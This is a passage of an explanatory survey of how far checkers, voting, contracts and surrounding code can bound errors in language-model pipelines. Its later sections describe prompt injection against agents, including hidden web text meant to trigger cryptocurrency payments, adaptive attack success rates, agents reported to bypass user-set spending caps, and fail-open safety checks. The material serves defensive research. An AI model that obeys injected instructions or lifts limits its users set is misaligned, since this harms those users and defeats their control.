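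The solver then looks for a situation in which the rules and premises hold but the conclusion is false. If none exists, the answer is valid. Otherwise, the service can return that situation as a counterexample.

The paper's example is a park with a regular fee of $50. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot says no. Seniors get 40% off, but every discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also buy credits at $0.60 each and use them as dollars for up to half of the admission, but then the discount is at most 25%.

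| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| With the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| Actual cost before tax | $32.50 | $32.13 ($9 for the credits, $23.13 in cash) |
| Actual cost with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The senior can get in by using credits, so the chatbot's "no" doesn't follow from the policy. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the "no" valid, but the solver found the counterexample.

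Once the rules are in logical form, the solver's answer is as certain as a proof, but the translation into that form may be wrong. Three models can misread a sentence in the same way, and their agreement would then give the wrong formula full confidence. The policy may also have no single correct translation. One airline in the study tells passengers they "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay, without making clear whether this includes passengers who took the flight. It also denies refunds to people who missed a flight that operated, but lists exceptions elsewhere, such as passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation produced two rules that contradicted each other in that case. The service flagged the conflict, and a person had to fix it.

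In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) also argues that a program can prove that an output meets a stated specification, given the data a model has extracted, but that proving a diagnosis correct would require a formal description of the world. Koomullil's system therefore names the assumptions that depend on a model or a person, so that a downstream system can refuse a certificate whose assumptions it doesn't accept.

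### How much an imperfect checker helps

A checker that relies on translation or on a model's judgement will accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. It can still lower the error rate a great deal. Say a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, and a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong answers | 5 | 95 |
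| 900 right answers | 810 | 90 |
| All 1,000 | 815 | 185 |

The downstream system receives 815 answers, of which 5 are wrong, or about 0.6%. The cost is that 185 answers need another attempt or a person, and 90 of those were right. In general, if a share $w$ of answers is wrong and the checker accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers and $r$ of right ones, the error rate among accepted answers is

$$\frac{wf}{wf + (1-w)r}$$

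The final error rate depends on the model as well as the checker. If half of the model's answers are wrong, the same checker leaves an error rate of 5.3%.

The 5% is an average over the mistakes in some test. A checker might reject every misread digit but accept every subtotal given in place of a total. If a new version of the model reads digits perfectly but gives the subtotal for 10% of invoices, the checker accepts all of the errors and 90% of the right answers. The error rate among accepted answers is then 11%, compared with 10% without a checker. Estimating $f$ also takes graded mistakes, which are scarce when the model is good. To show with 95% confidence that a checker accepts at most 5% of wrong answers, a tester needs 59 wrong answers, all rejected. At an error rate of 10%, the tester must grade about 590 answers to find that many.

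*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) presents a method for controlling these rates while the system is running. A checker that uses few resources scores each answer. The program accepts high scores, rejects low ones and sends the rest to a check that uses more resources but is always right. It also sends a small random share of the high- and low-scoring answers to that check, because otherwise it could not detect wrong acceptances. It uses the results to adjust the score thresholds, keeping $f$ and the share of right answers rejected near their targets even if the questions change over time. The method still needs the correct answer for some cases, and a limit on $f$ is not a limit on the error rate among accepted answers.

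That distinction affects how to read Amazon's figures. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy" and "mathematically rigorous guarantees". The later paper claims more than 99% soundness, but it defines soundness as the share of *all* decisions that are not wrong approvals, whereas logicians call a method sound only if it never approves anything false.

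The test used 563 questions and answers about public policy documents, each checked three times, which gives 1,689 decisions:

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 169 | 962 |
| Answers that were not valid | 10 | 548 |

The service wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. But it approved only 179 answers, so 5.6% of its approvals were wrong, which is the relevant error rate for a program that acts on approved answers. An and colleagues measure soundness over all decisions because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often any request will lead to a wrong approval. A checker that rejected everything would have a soundness of 100%, so they also report the share of valid answers that the service approved, which was only 14.9%.

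A third of the answers in this test were invalid, far more than a good chatbot would produce. If only 10% were invalid and the service accepted the same shares of valid and invalid answers as in the test, it would approve about 14% of all answers, and about 1.3% of those approvals would be wrong. The researchers made most of the invalid answers by altering valid ones, for example by removing a condition. They acknowledge that chatbots' own errors may differ, so real mistakes may be harder or easier to catch.

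The logic improved only moderately on a simpler checker that required three language model judges to agree. The judges were wrong in 7.6% of their approvals, but they approved more than twice as many valid answers as the logic did. In the airline study, after experts spent several hours correcting the rules, the service approved 20 of 44 valid answers and none of 18 invalid ones. This is encouraging, but 20 correct approvals can only limit the share of wrong approvals to about 14%, and even that assumes all the test cases were new. About two thirds of the test cases were not held out from the correction work.

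When approval rates are low, a developer may be tempted to let the model revise its answer until it passes. On the policies of six businesses, three rounds of revision with the solver's feedback raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Many of these revisions probably added a missing condition and made the answer correct. But each new attempt gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong answer. If a model always gets a question wrong, in a slightly different way each time, a checker that misses 5% of wrong answers has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 20 attempts.

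The Amazon test included 14 questions that the documents don't answer, and the researchers allowed up to ten revisions of each answer. After revision, Automated Reasoning checks approved an answer to one of these questions, the three judges approved answers to nine, and three other checkers approved answers to all 14. A limit on the error rate must therefore come from testing the whole procedure, including the revisions.

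### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, makes a larger proposal, which would apply proof to what an AI system does in the world. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or at least a quantitative bound, that the system meets the specification in that world model. For an electricity grid, the bound might be that the controller's next action has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout.

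The proof applies only to the world as the model describes it. If the model of the grid leaves out the possibility that a storm brings down two lines at once, the bound can be correct in the model and wrong for the grid. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete sets of rules that such proofs need. The specification may also be inadequate. "No harm to people" is harder to define than "no blackout", and a capable system might find an action that meets the definition and still does harm. The sorting program shows how easily that can happen even in a simple task.

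The proposal partly addresses the first doubt because a world model can include uncertainty, and a separate monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens. If the predictions stop matching, a simpler backup controller can take over. This resembles the pairing of a complex channel with a simple one in nuclear protection systems. It works if the monitor detects the mismatch early enough and the backup is safe, which the designers again have to establish for the physical system.

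Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme based on these ideas with £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

The programme has since changed course for two reasons, according to *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan from May 2026. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA redirected £18 million set aside for fine-tuning models to tools that let existing AI agents write and check proofs. International agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software.

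Software is a sensible place to start because its rules are already written down. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which components with formal proofs, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a crewed helicopter. The proofs took human effort that grew steeply with the size of the system, but AI agents may now be able to do this work. Ammann expects that trust will then rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the current programme develops ways for people to examine them.

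ARIA's current call for proposals under *Safeguarded AI* therefore invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and to state which attacks and assumptions the proofs cover. A separate team then attacks each verified system, which can expose false assumptions that a proof checker would not detect.

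## What happens to a bound when many model calls are combined?

A chain of model calls has a weaker bound than any of its calls, because one failure can spoil the result. Repeating each call and taking a vote can reverse this, and one system has completed more than a million steps this way without an error. But voting doesn't help when the repeated calls make the same mistake. A bound on one call applies inside a chain only if it covers the inputs that earlier calls produce.

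### How failures add up

Suppose a company processes each invoice with a series of model calls, from reading the page to scheduling the payment, and every call must succeed. If each call succeeds 99% of the time and the calls fail independently, all $n$ calls succeed with probability $0.99^n$.

| Calls in the chain | All succeed, if failures are independent | All succeed, at least, without that assumption |
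|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 90% |
| 70 | 49.5% | 30% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 0% |

The last column comes from adding the failure limits. In 1,000 runs of a ten-call chain, each call fails about ten times, for about 100 failures in all. These spoil 100 runs if each failure falls in a different run, but only ten if the ten calls always fail together. The chain's failure rate is therefore between 1% and 10%, and someone who doesn't know how the failures overlap can promise only that it won't exceed 10%. For a chain of 100 calls, the limits add up to 100%, which is useless because no failure rate can exceed that.

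Uncertainty about the limits themselves also adds up. If a tester has 95% confidence in each of ten limits, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 50%. To show with 95% confidence that a ten-call chain fails at most 1% of the time, the tester could show with 99.5% confidence that each call fails at most 0.1% of the time. That takes about 5,300 error-free tests per call, or 53,000 in total. Testing the chain as a whole takes 300 error-free runs, or 3,000 calls, but the tester has to repeat them whenever any part of the chain changes.

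### Voting until one answer leads

In 1956 John von Neumann showed how to build a machine as reliable as desired from parts that sometimes fail. The machine has many copies of each part and repeatedly takes majority votes among them, which corrects errors before they accumulate. This works only if each part's error rate is below a threshold, and von Neumann assumed that the parts fail independently.

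Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied a similar idea to language models. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least $2^{20} - 1$, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier work, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

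MAKER prompts the model separately for each move. The prompt contains a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. Ordinary code collects replies to the same prompt until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other, then puts the winning position in the next prompt.

Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$ and all wrong votes go to the same answer. This is the worst case, since a wrong answer is less likely to win when the wrong votes are split. The right answer's lead is then a random walk that starts at 0, rises by 1 with probability $p$ and falls by 1 with probability $1-p$. The vote ends when the lead reaches $k$ or $-k$.

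Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins. If it contains $w$ wrong votes, it contains $w+k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The wrong answer wins this mirror sequence, which has probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The original is more likely by a factor of $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$, whatever $w$ is. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the right answer's total chance of winning exceeds the wrong answer's by the same factor:

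$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With $p = 0.99$, the results for the 20-disk puzzle are:

| Required lead $k$ | Wrong decisions per step | Average votes per step | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | Practically never |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.0 | Practically never |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

Raising the required lead by one makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer and adds about one vote per step. A task 99 times as long would therefore need a lead only one vote larger. The formula also shows that voting can lower accuracy. If a model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time with a lead of $k = 3$ and under 2% of the time with $k = 10$.

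### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rates of several models on sample steps and chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model, because they expected it to cost the least in total among the commercial ones. They required a lead of 3 votes. The first vote on each step used temperature 0 and the others used 0.1, so that the replies could differ. For replies of ordinary length, the error rate was around 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the system would solve the whole puzzle about 35% of the time with a required lead of 2, and 99.9% of the time with a lead of 3. The actual run made no errors. Most steps were settled within the first three rounds, although one took 18.

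MAKER also discarded any reply that reached 750 tokens or broke the required format, and asked the model again. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model had become confused and kept repeating itself. Replies in the wrong format were also more likely to contain a wrong move, so Meyerson and colleagues stopped using a program that repaired the format. Enforcing the format with constrained decoding would remove the same warning sign.

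Suspect replies were too rare for the filter to change the average error rate much. It mainly reduced repeated mistakes on the same step. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole puzzle. Without the filter, both were wrong on far more steps than that, and the filter removed some of these cases.

An earlier check was too small to rule out repeated mistakes. Two runs over the same 10,000 steps had no step that was wrong both times, but by the $3/n$ rule, this only limits such double errors to about 3 in 10,000, which could still mean more than 300 in the full puzzle. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) describes a case where a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, even though they were a thousand times more common than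 they would be if failures were independent.

The puzzle suited the method unusually well. Every prompt included the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. Each step had one right answer in a fixed format, which let a program count votes by comparing text. The steps were all of the same kind, and the error rate stayed about the same as the number of disks rose. The researchers knew the right move at every step, so they could measure the error rate in advance and choose $k$ accordingly.

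A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted to test whether a model can carry out a very long procedure, and MAKER shows that it can. Many real tasks lack the features that made this possible. An agent may have to work out its own steps, and two good plans rarely match word for word. Even in the puzzle, if one call makes several moves, two replies agree only when all the moves match, so the expected cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. Meyerson and colleagues report promising results from early experiments on multiplying large numbers, in which other model calls decided how to divide up the problem.

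### When the voters share their mistakes

Suppose three voters each misread 5% of invoices, and a program takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong on

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

of invoices. Now suppose that two of the five percentage points are the same for all three, perhaps because some invoices print the subtotal where the total normally goes. The majority is then wrong on at least 2% of invoices, and adding a hundred more voters with the same weakness wouldn't help. Without any assumption about the overlap, the majority could be wrong up to 7.5% of the time, which is worse than one voter alone. This would happen if each pair of voters made the same mistakes on a different 2.5% of invoices. Overlapping failures reduce the failure rate of a chain, but they undermine a vote.

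Software engineers had already faced this problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system uses the majority's output. Engineers hoped that different teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, which consisted of a million more.

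The individual programs were very reliable, with six never failing and an average failure rate of 0.07%. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. For example, the program has to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one student did this by checking the angle at one of the points, and handled an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a single university's teaching can't explain them. They concluded that voting may be much less reliable than the independence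 assumption predicts, but not that it is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different languages gave little protection. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

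Most of the faulty programs reflected the same misconception. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points form a long, flat triangle, the two circles differ because the smallest one has the longest side as its diameter and the third point lies inside it.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless found voting worthwhile. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three failed 131 times. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. At least one failure occurred in 32% of groups of three, compared with 44% of single programs. Voting worked well against isolated mistakes but had little effect on the common one.

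### How much do language models have in common?

Using models from several companies doesn't make their errors independent. If two models both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly and there are three wrong options, they would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports much higher agreement for some pairs, including 97% for two related models from Meta. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A company that picks the two most accurate models may therefore get two that make similar mistakes.

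In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means errors rise and fall together exactly. Typical values for human forecasters are 0.1 to 0.3. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. This also applies to people, so it can't easily explain why the models' correlation is so much higher.

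Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the rate if the models' errors are independent. For two models that are each wrong 5% of the time, it is 0.25%. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, the total is 1.4%, almost six times as high.

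One study tested 15 open models on true and false claims from five datasets and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. One comparison used a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal values. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9% compared with 9.8%), and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The accuracy of the second model therefore matters at least as much as who made it.

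Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model separately about two claims that can't both be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they share an error. The share of such cases is a lower bound on how often the models are wrong together, but a downstream system needs an upper bound. The share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim is an upper bound, but a loose one. It has to include all the cases in which both models are right, because the answers alone can't distinguish these from cases in which both confidently choose the same false claim.

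Larger panels run into the same limit. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli that nine leading models used as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If every pair of votes has correlation $\rho$, then $n$ votes are worth

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.44$, nine votes are worth about two, and no number of votes is worth more than 2.3.

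### Contracts between the steps

Chains raise a different problem, because each step relies on the one before it. Assume-guarantee contracts apply the preconditions and postconditions of ordinary software to chains. Two components can be connected if the first one's guarantee ensures what the second one assumes. With language models, each guarantee holds only with some probability.

Suppose one call reads the total on an invoice and is right 99% of the time. A second call decides who has to approve the payment, which depends on the amount. When the total is right, it chooses the right person 98% of the time. The probability that both are right is

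$$P(\text{total right}) \times P(\text{approver right} \mid \text{total right}) = 0.99 \times 0.98 = 97.0\%$$

This calculation doesn't assume independence, but the 98% must be the success rate on the invoices whose totals the first call reads correctly. If a tester measured it on a cleaner set of invoices, the calculated result may be too high.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) applies such contracts to systems other than language models. Its main example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which takes the middle value of three distance readings. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's is guaranteed if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are close to the true distance, so the middle one must be close too, whatever the camera reports.

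A proof therefore covers those conditions, and the testers can use their simulations on the rest. Suppose the conditions hold 80% of the time and the system has to work in 99% of cases. The testers only need to show that it fails at most 5% of the time in the other 20% of cases, which takes about 60 error-free tests instead of 300. In both of their case studies, Vin and colleagues got a stronger guarantee this way than by testing the whole system with the same amount of computation.

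In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a chain of contracts for agents based on language models. Their example is a care robot that checks on residents in three rooms. The first layer compares the robot's plan with its instructions and the home's rules. The second uses sensors to decide whether the robot may act in its current surroundings, and blocks a room where a medical procedure is in progress. The third limits speed and force while the robot moves. They argue that one filter can't perform all three checks, because the information for each becomes available at a different time. The argument is convincing for a robot, but it doesn't provide the probabilities for the contracts.

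For illustration, Bensalem and colleagues give the three layers success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%. The failure rates add up to 23%, so the chance that all three layers succeed is at least 77%. If the second and third layers do better on cases that have passed the earlier checks, with rates of 94% and 96%, multiplying the three rates gives an 85.7% chance. Nobody has measured these rates on such a robot. Multiplying conditional rates in this way is valid for any three events, but the second and third rates are hard to measure, and Bensalem and colleagues accept that current methods can't do this reliably for agents.

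The paper also presents a formula as a lower bound on safety when it is really an upper bound. The formula starts from the 77% and adds, for each pair of layers, the probability that both fail. But when all three layers fail, it subtracts that case three times and adds it back three times, so the case doesn't count as a failure. In the paper's example, the formula gives 83.0%, although the exact figure under the same assumptions is 82.6%.

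### When one output changes the next input

Leoveanu-Condrei's contract layer works on a smaller scale, around each model call. It checks the input and the output, and when a check fails, it can send the error message to the model and ask for a correction. The developer runs the call many times and counts how often every check passes. To simplify the reporting, Leoveanu-Condrei divides the checks into groups and multiplies their pass rates as if they were independent. Two groups that each pass 90% of the time would get a combined rate of 81%, although the true rate could be anything from 80% to 90%. The developer can count how often both groups passed in the same runs, so the approximation is unnecessary.

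What happens after a contract fails matters more in a chain of calls than in a single call. The surrounding function still runs and may return the model's unchecked output or a safe default, so the next call may receive an input that violates its assumptions. Even a default can cause errors. If a failed invoice reading returns a total of 0, the next step may treat the invoice as having nothing to pay.

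A chain can also lose its bound even when every contract holds. Suppose a company uses one call to summarise an invoice and a second to find the total in the summary. The first call's contract requires the summary to include every amount. The company then switches the first call to a new model that meets the contract but lists the subtotal first. If the second model tends to choose the first amount, its error rate could rise sharply, even though it hasn't changed. Leoveanu-Condrei calls two agents that satisfy the same contracts equivalent with respect to those contracts, but the next model reads the whole text, including details that the contracts don't cover.

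MAKER largely avoided this problem. Each call received only the strategy, the position and the last move, in a fixed format. If the previous steps were right, the input was the same whichever reply had won the vote. An error rate measured on sample positions therefore also applied inside the chain. An exact checker between steps can have a similar effect if it leaves only one acceptable output.

An agent that carries a long conversation from step to step has no such fixed input. Each reply becomes part of the prompt for all later ones, so a small early change can alter everything that follows. Testing the steps separately therefore gives little basis for a bound on the whole task, so the developer has to test complete tasks from real use.

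## What can the surrounding program guarantee if the model is wrong or under attack?

A program can limit the effects of a model's output, even if an attacker controls every word of it. A payment assistant whose only account holds €500 can't spend €600, whatever the model writes. But the program usually can't guarantee that a payment it allows is the right one, and strict limits block some legitimate actions.

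### Why an average error rate doesn't limit an attacker

An average error rate applies to inputs that nobody chose in order to cause a failure. If a model fails on one invoice in 10,000, normal use produces about one wrong payment per 10,000 invoices. But an attacker who finds an invoice that triggers the failure can send it 1,000 times and get 1,000 wrong payments. Someone who tries 10,000 random invoices has a 63% chance of finding at least one such invoice. VALID's bound avoids this problem because it holds for every prompt, but most of the other bounds are averages.

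The best-known attack of this kind is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email or a web page. The model receives its user's instructions and this material as one sequence of tokens, and it may follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker needs no access to the model or the program. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

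Recent models resist known injections well, but attackers can change their text when it fails. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models as agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed injection and then with up to 64 attempts that adapted to the agent's responses. These are the success rates for four of them:

| Model | Fixed injection | After adaptation | After adaptation, when the attack had to change something in the application |
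|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

The fixed test predicted results on the adaptive test poorly. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 looked about equally safe on the fixed test, and both looked safer than Sonnet 5, which was the most resistant of the seven models on the adaptive test.

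Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker has more attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a benchmark on which attacks against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For GPT-5.6 Sol the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of 15 would have succeeded against Sol about 38% of the time. The observed 20.0% suggests that attacks nearly always fail on some test cases and succeed easily on others, and a real attacker can look for the easy ones.

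For the same reason, a long run of failed attacks proves little. By the $3/n$ rule, 6,000 tests on random inputs without a failure would bound the error rate at 0.05%. But after 6,000 failed injection attempts, software developer Willison (2026) warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed. He advises against deploying a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

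### Three strengths of constraint

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* describes a 2026 test of nine defences against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user received it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

Weng and colleagues distinguish three strengths of constraint by what it takes to break them. For an assistant that may spend at most €500 a day, they would look like this:

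| Constraint | How it works | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested in the prompt | The prompt tells the model not to spend more than €500 a day | A model error or an injected instruction |
| Checked in code | The program adds up the day's payments and rejects any that would exceed €500 | A bug in the check |
| Impossible to violate | The assistant can use only one account, which receives €500 a day and allows no overdraft or carry-over | Nothing the model writes |

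A check in code can have bugs. If it tests each payment separately, two payments of €400 will pass. If two requests arrive together, both may pass before the program has recorded either. The third constraint avoids these bugs, but only if the bank enforces the balance and nobody gives the assistant a second account.

The assistant must also be unable to change the limit, because a limit it can raise gives little more protection than an instruction in the prompt. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten leading models tested at Cornell Tech and Yale bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps.

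The surrounding program can enforce only the constraints that its code can check reliably. *Semantic Integrity Constraints* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts constraints on this basis. Ordinary code can check a number's range, a text's length, or whether an extracted passage appears word for word in the source. Checking whether a summary is faithful to its source requires another model, which can also be wrong. Even an exact check may accept a harmful output. A program can confirm that an account number appears on an invoice, but if an attacker wrote the invoice, the attacker's own number will pass.

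### What agent programs check in practice

In October 2026 Weng and colleagues published a study of 496 places where programs call a language model, in 40 popular open-source agent systems. They wanted to compare the checks in each program with the checks it needs. Someone who reads the code first tends to overlook whatever its developers overlooked, so they divided the work among four AI agents:

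1. One agent read the code and described what the call has to achieve, without mentioning how the program does it.
2. A second agent saw only this description and wrote the expected contract. It could include a constraint only if it could give an example of a failure that would happen without it, and if the constraint rejected no legitimate output.
3. A third agent saw only the code and listed the constraints the program enforces.
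4. A fourth agent compared the two lists.

Three of the researchers reviewed the results, in full or in samples, and corrected them.

Of the 917 kinds of output that these calls produce, 48% determine what the program does next or run as code. In 73% of those cases, no person sees the output. The programs met only 37% of the 2,699 expected constraints in full. Although 82% of the calls had checks both before and after, only 5.3% satisfied their whole expected contract. Many programs check the form of a reply but not whether its content is acceptable.

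Asking a model to check something offers little protection if the program treats an unexpected or missing reply as approval. STORM, which writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes." or "No." The program rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lower-case "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google, has an optional safety check that asks a model whether an action complies with a policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program allows the action.

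Most of the gaps would not help an attacker. Weng and colleagues examined 1,697 of them and judged 290 technically exploitable. For 114 of those, the missing constraint would have blocked or narrowed the attack. They grouped the 114 into 60 mechanisms and triggered 38 of them. Some needed no attacker because the model made the mistake by itself. Of the 22 mechanisms they did not trigger, 15 failed because the model or the service running it refused the request. A developer who switches to another model could lose that protection even if the code stays the same.

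Fixes in code stopped the original exploit for all 38 mechanisms, but fully blocked only 23 of them. Most of the other 15 required either judging meaning, which simple pattern matching can't do, or stronger isolation than a patch could add. The tests used one model and up to ten wordings of each attack, so they show that these failures can happen, but not how often.

### How much depends on the researchers' judgement?

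The expected contracts are the weakest part of the study, because no independent authority defines what a call must guarantee. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might choose somewhat different constraints. The reviewers agreed closely, but all of them co-wrote the study and followed the same guidelines. The first agent had also seen the code, so its description could have carried over some of the developers' choices. The reviewers marked 48 descriptions as not neutral enough, but leaving those out changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point.

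The 63% unmet share includes constraints that were partially enforced. In 39% of cases, the program enforced the constraint for some values or paths but not for others. Counting these as met would lower the unmet share to 24%. If they still count as unmet, but half of all unmet constraints are excluded as unnecessary, 46% of the remaining constraints would be unmet.

The 5.3% depends even more on judgement, because one disputed constraint can fail a whole call. It shouldn't be read as the share of calls that are safe. The 38 working exploits depend much less on judgement, because the researchers defined success in advance and then ran the code.

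### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control records where each value came from and restricts what the program may do with it, so unlike a check on the output, it doesn't have to recognise a bad value. Every value carries an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public or secret). When the program combines two values, the result is untrusted if either value was untrusted, and secret if either was secret.

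Suppose a user asks the payment assistant to pay an invoice that arrived by email. The user's request is trusted and the invoice is untrusted. If a model reads the account number from the invoice, its reply is untrusted too, even if it is correct. The payment tool requires a trusted account number, so the program blocks the payment. An attacker can't avoid the block by writing more persuasive text, because the rule doesn't depend on what the text says.

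Once a model reads an untrusted document, such as an invoice, everything it later writes could be untrusted, including its plans. Willison's dual-LLM pattern therefore uses two models. One plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data. The other reads that data but has no tools and can only return values.

Labels are easy to get wrong in the details. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found such a mistake in CaMeL, a leading system that develops the dual-LLM pattern. A simplified version shows the problem:

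```
rich = True
if balance <= threshold:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(...)
```

The balance is secret, so anything that depends on it should be secret too. CaMeL adds the secret label to `rich` only if the program runs the line that changes it. When the balance is high, the program skips that line and `rich` keeps its public label. The program then sends the email, which reveals that the balance is high.

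### What the LLMbda proof guarantees

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to rule out such mistakes. Every value and every conversation with a model has a label, and each step of a program passes the labels on. The program can also open a separate conversation for untrusted text and then discard that conversation.

A proof in Lean shows that the language has a property called noninterference. If two runs start with the same trusted data and differ only in untrusted data, their trusted results must match. For example, changing the text of an email can't change a trusted account number. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running, and it doesn't assume that the model behaves well.

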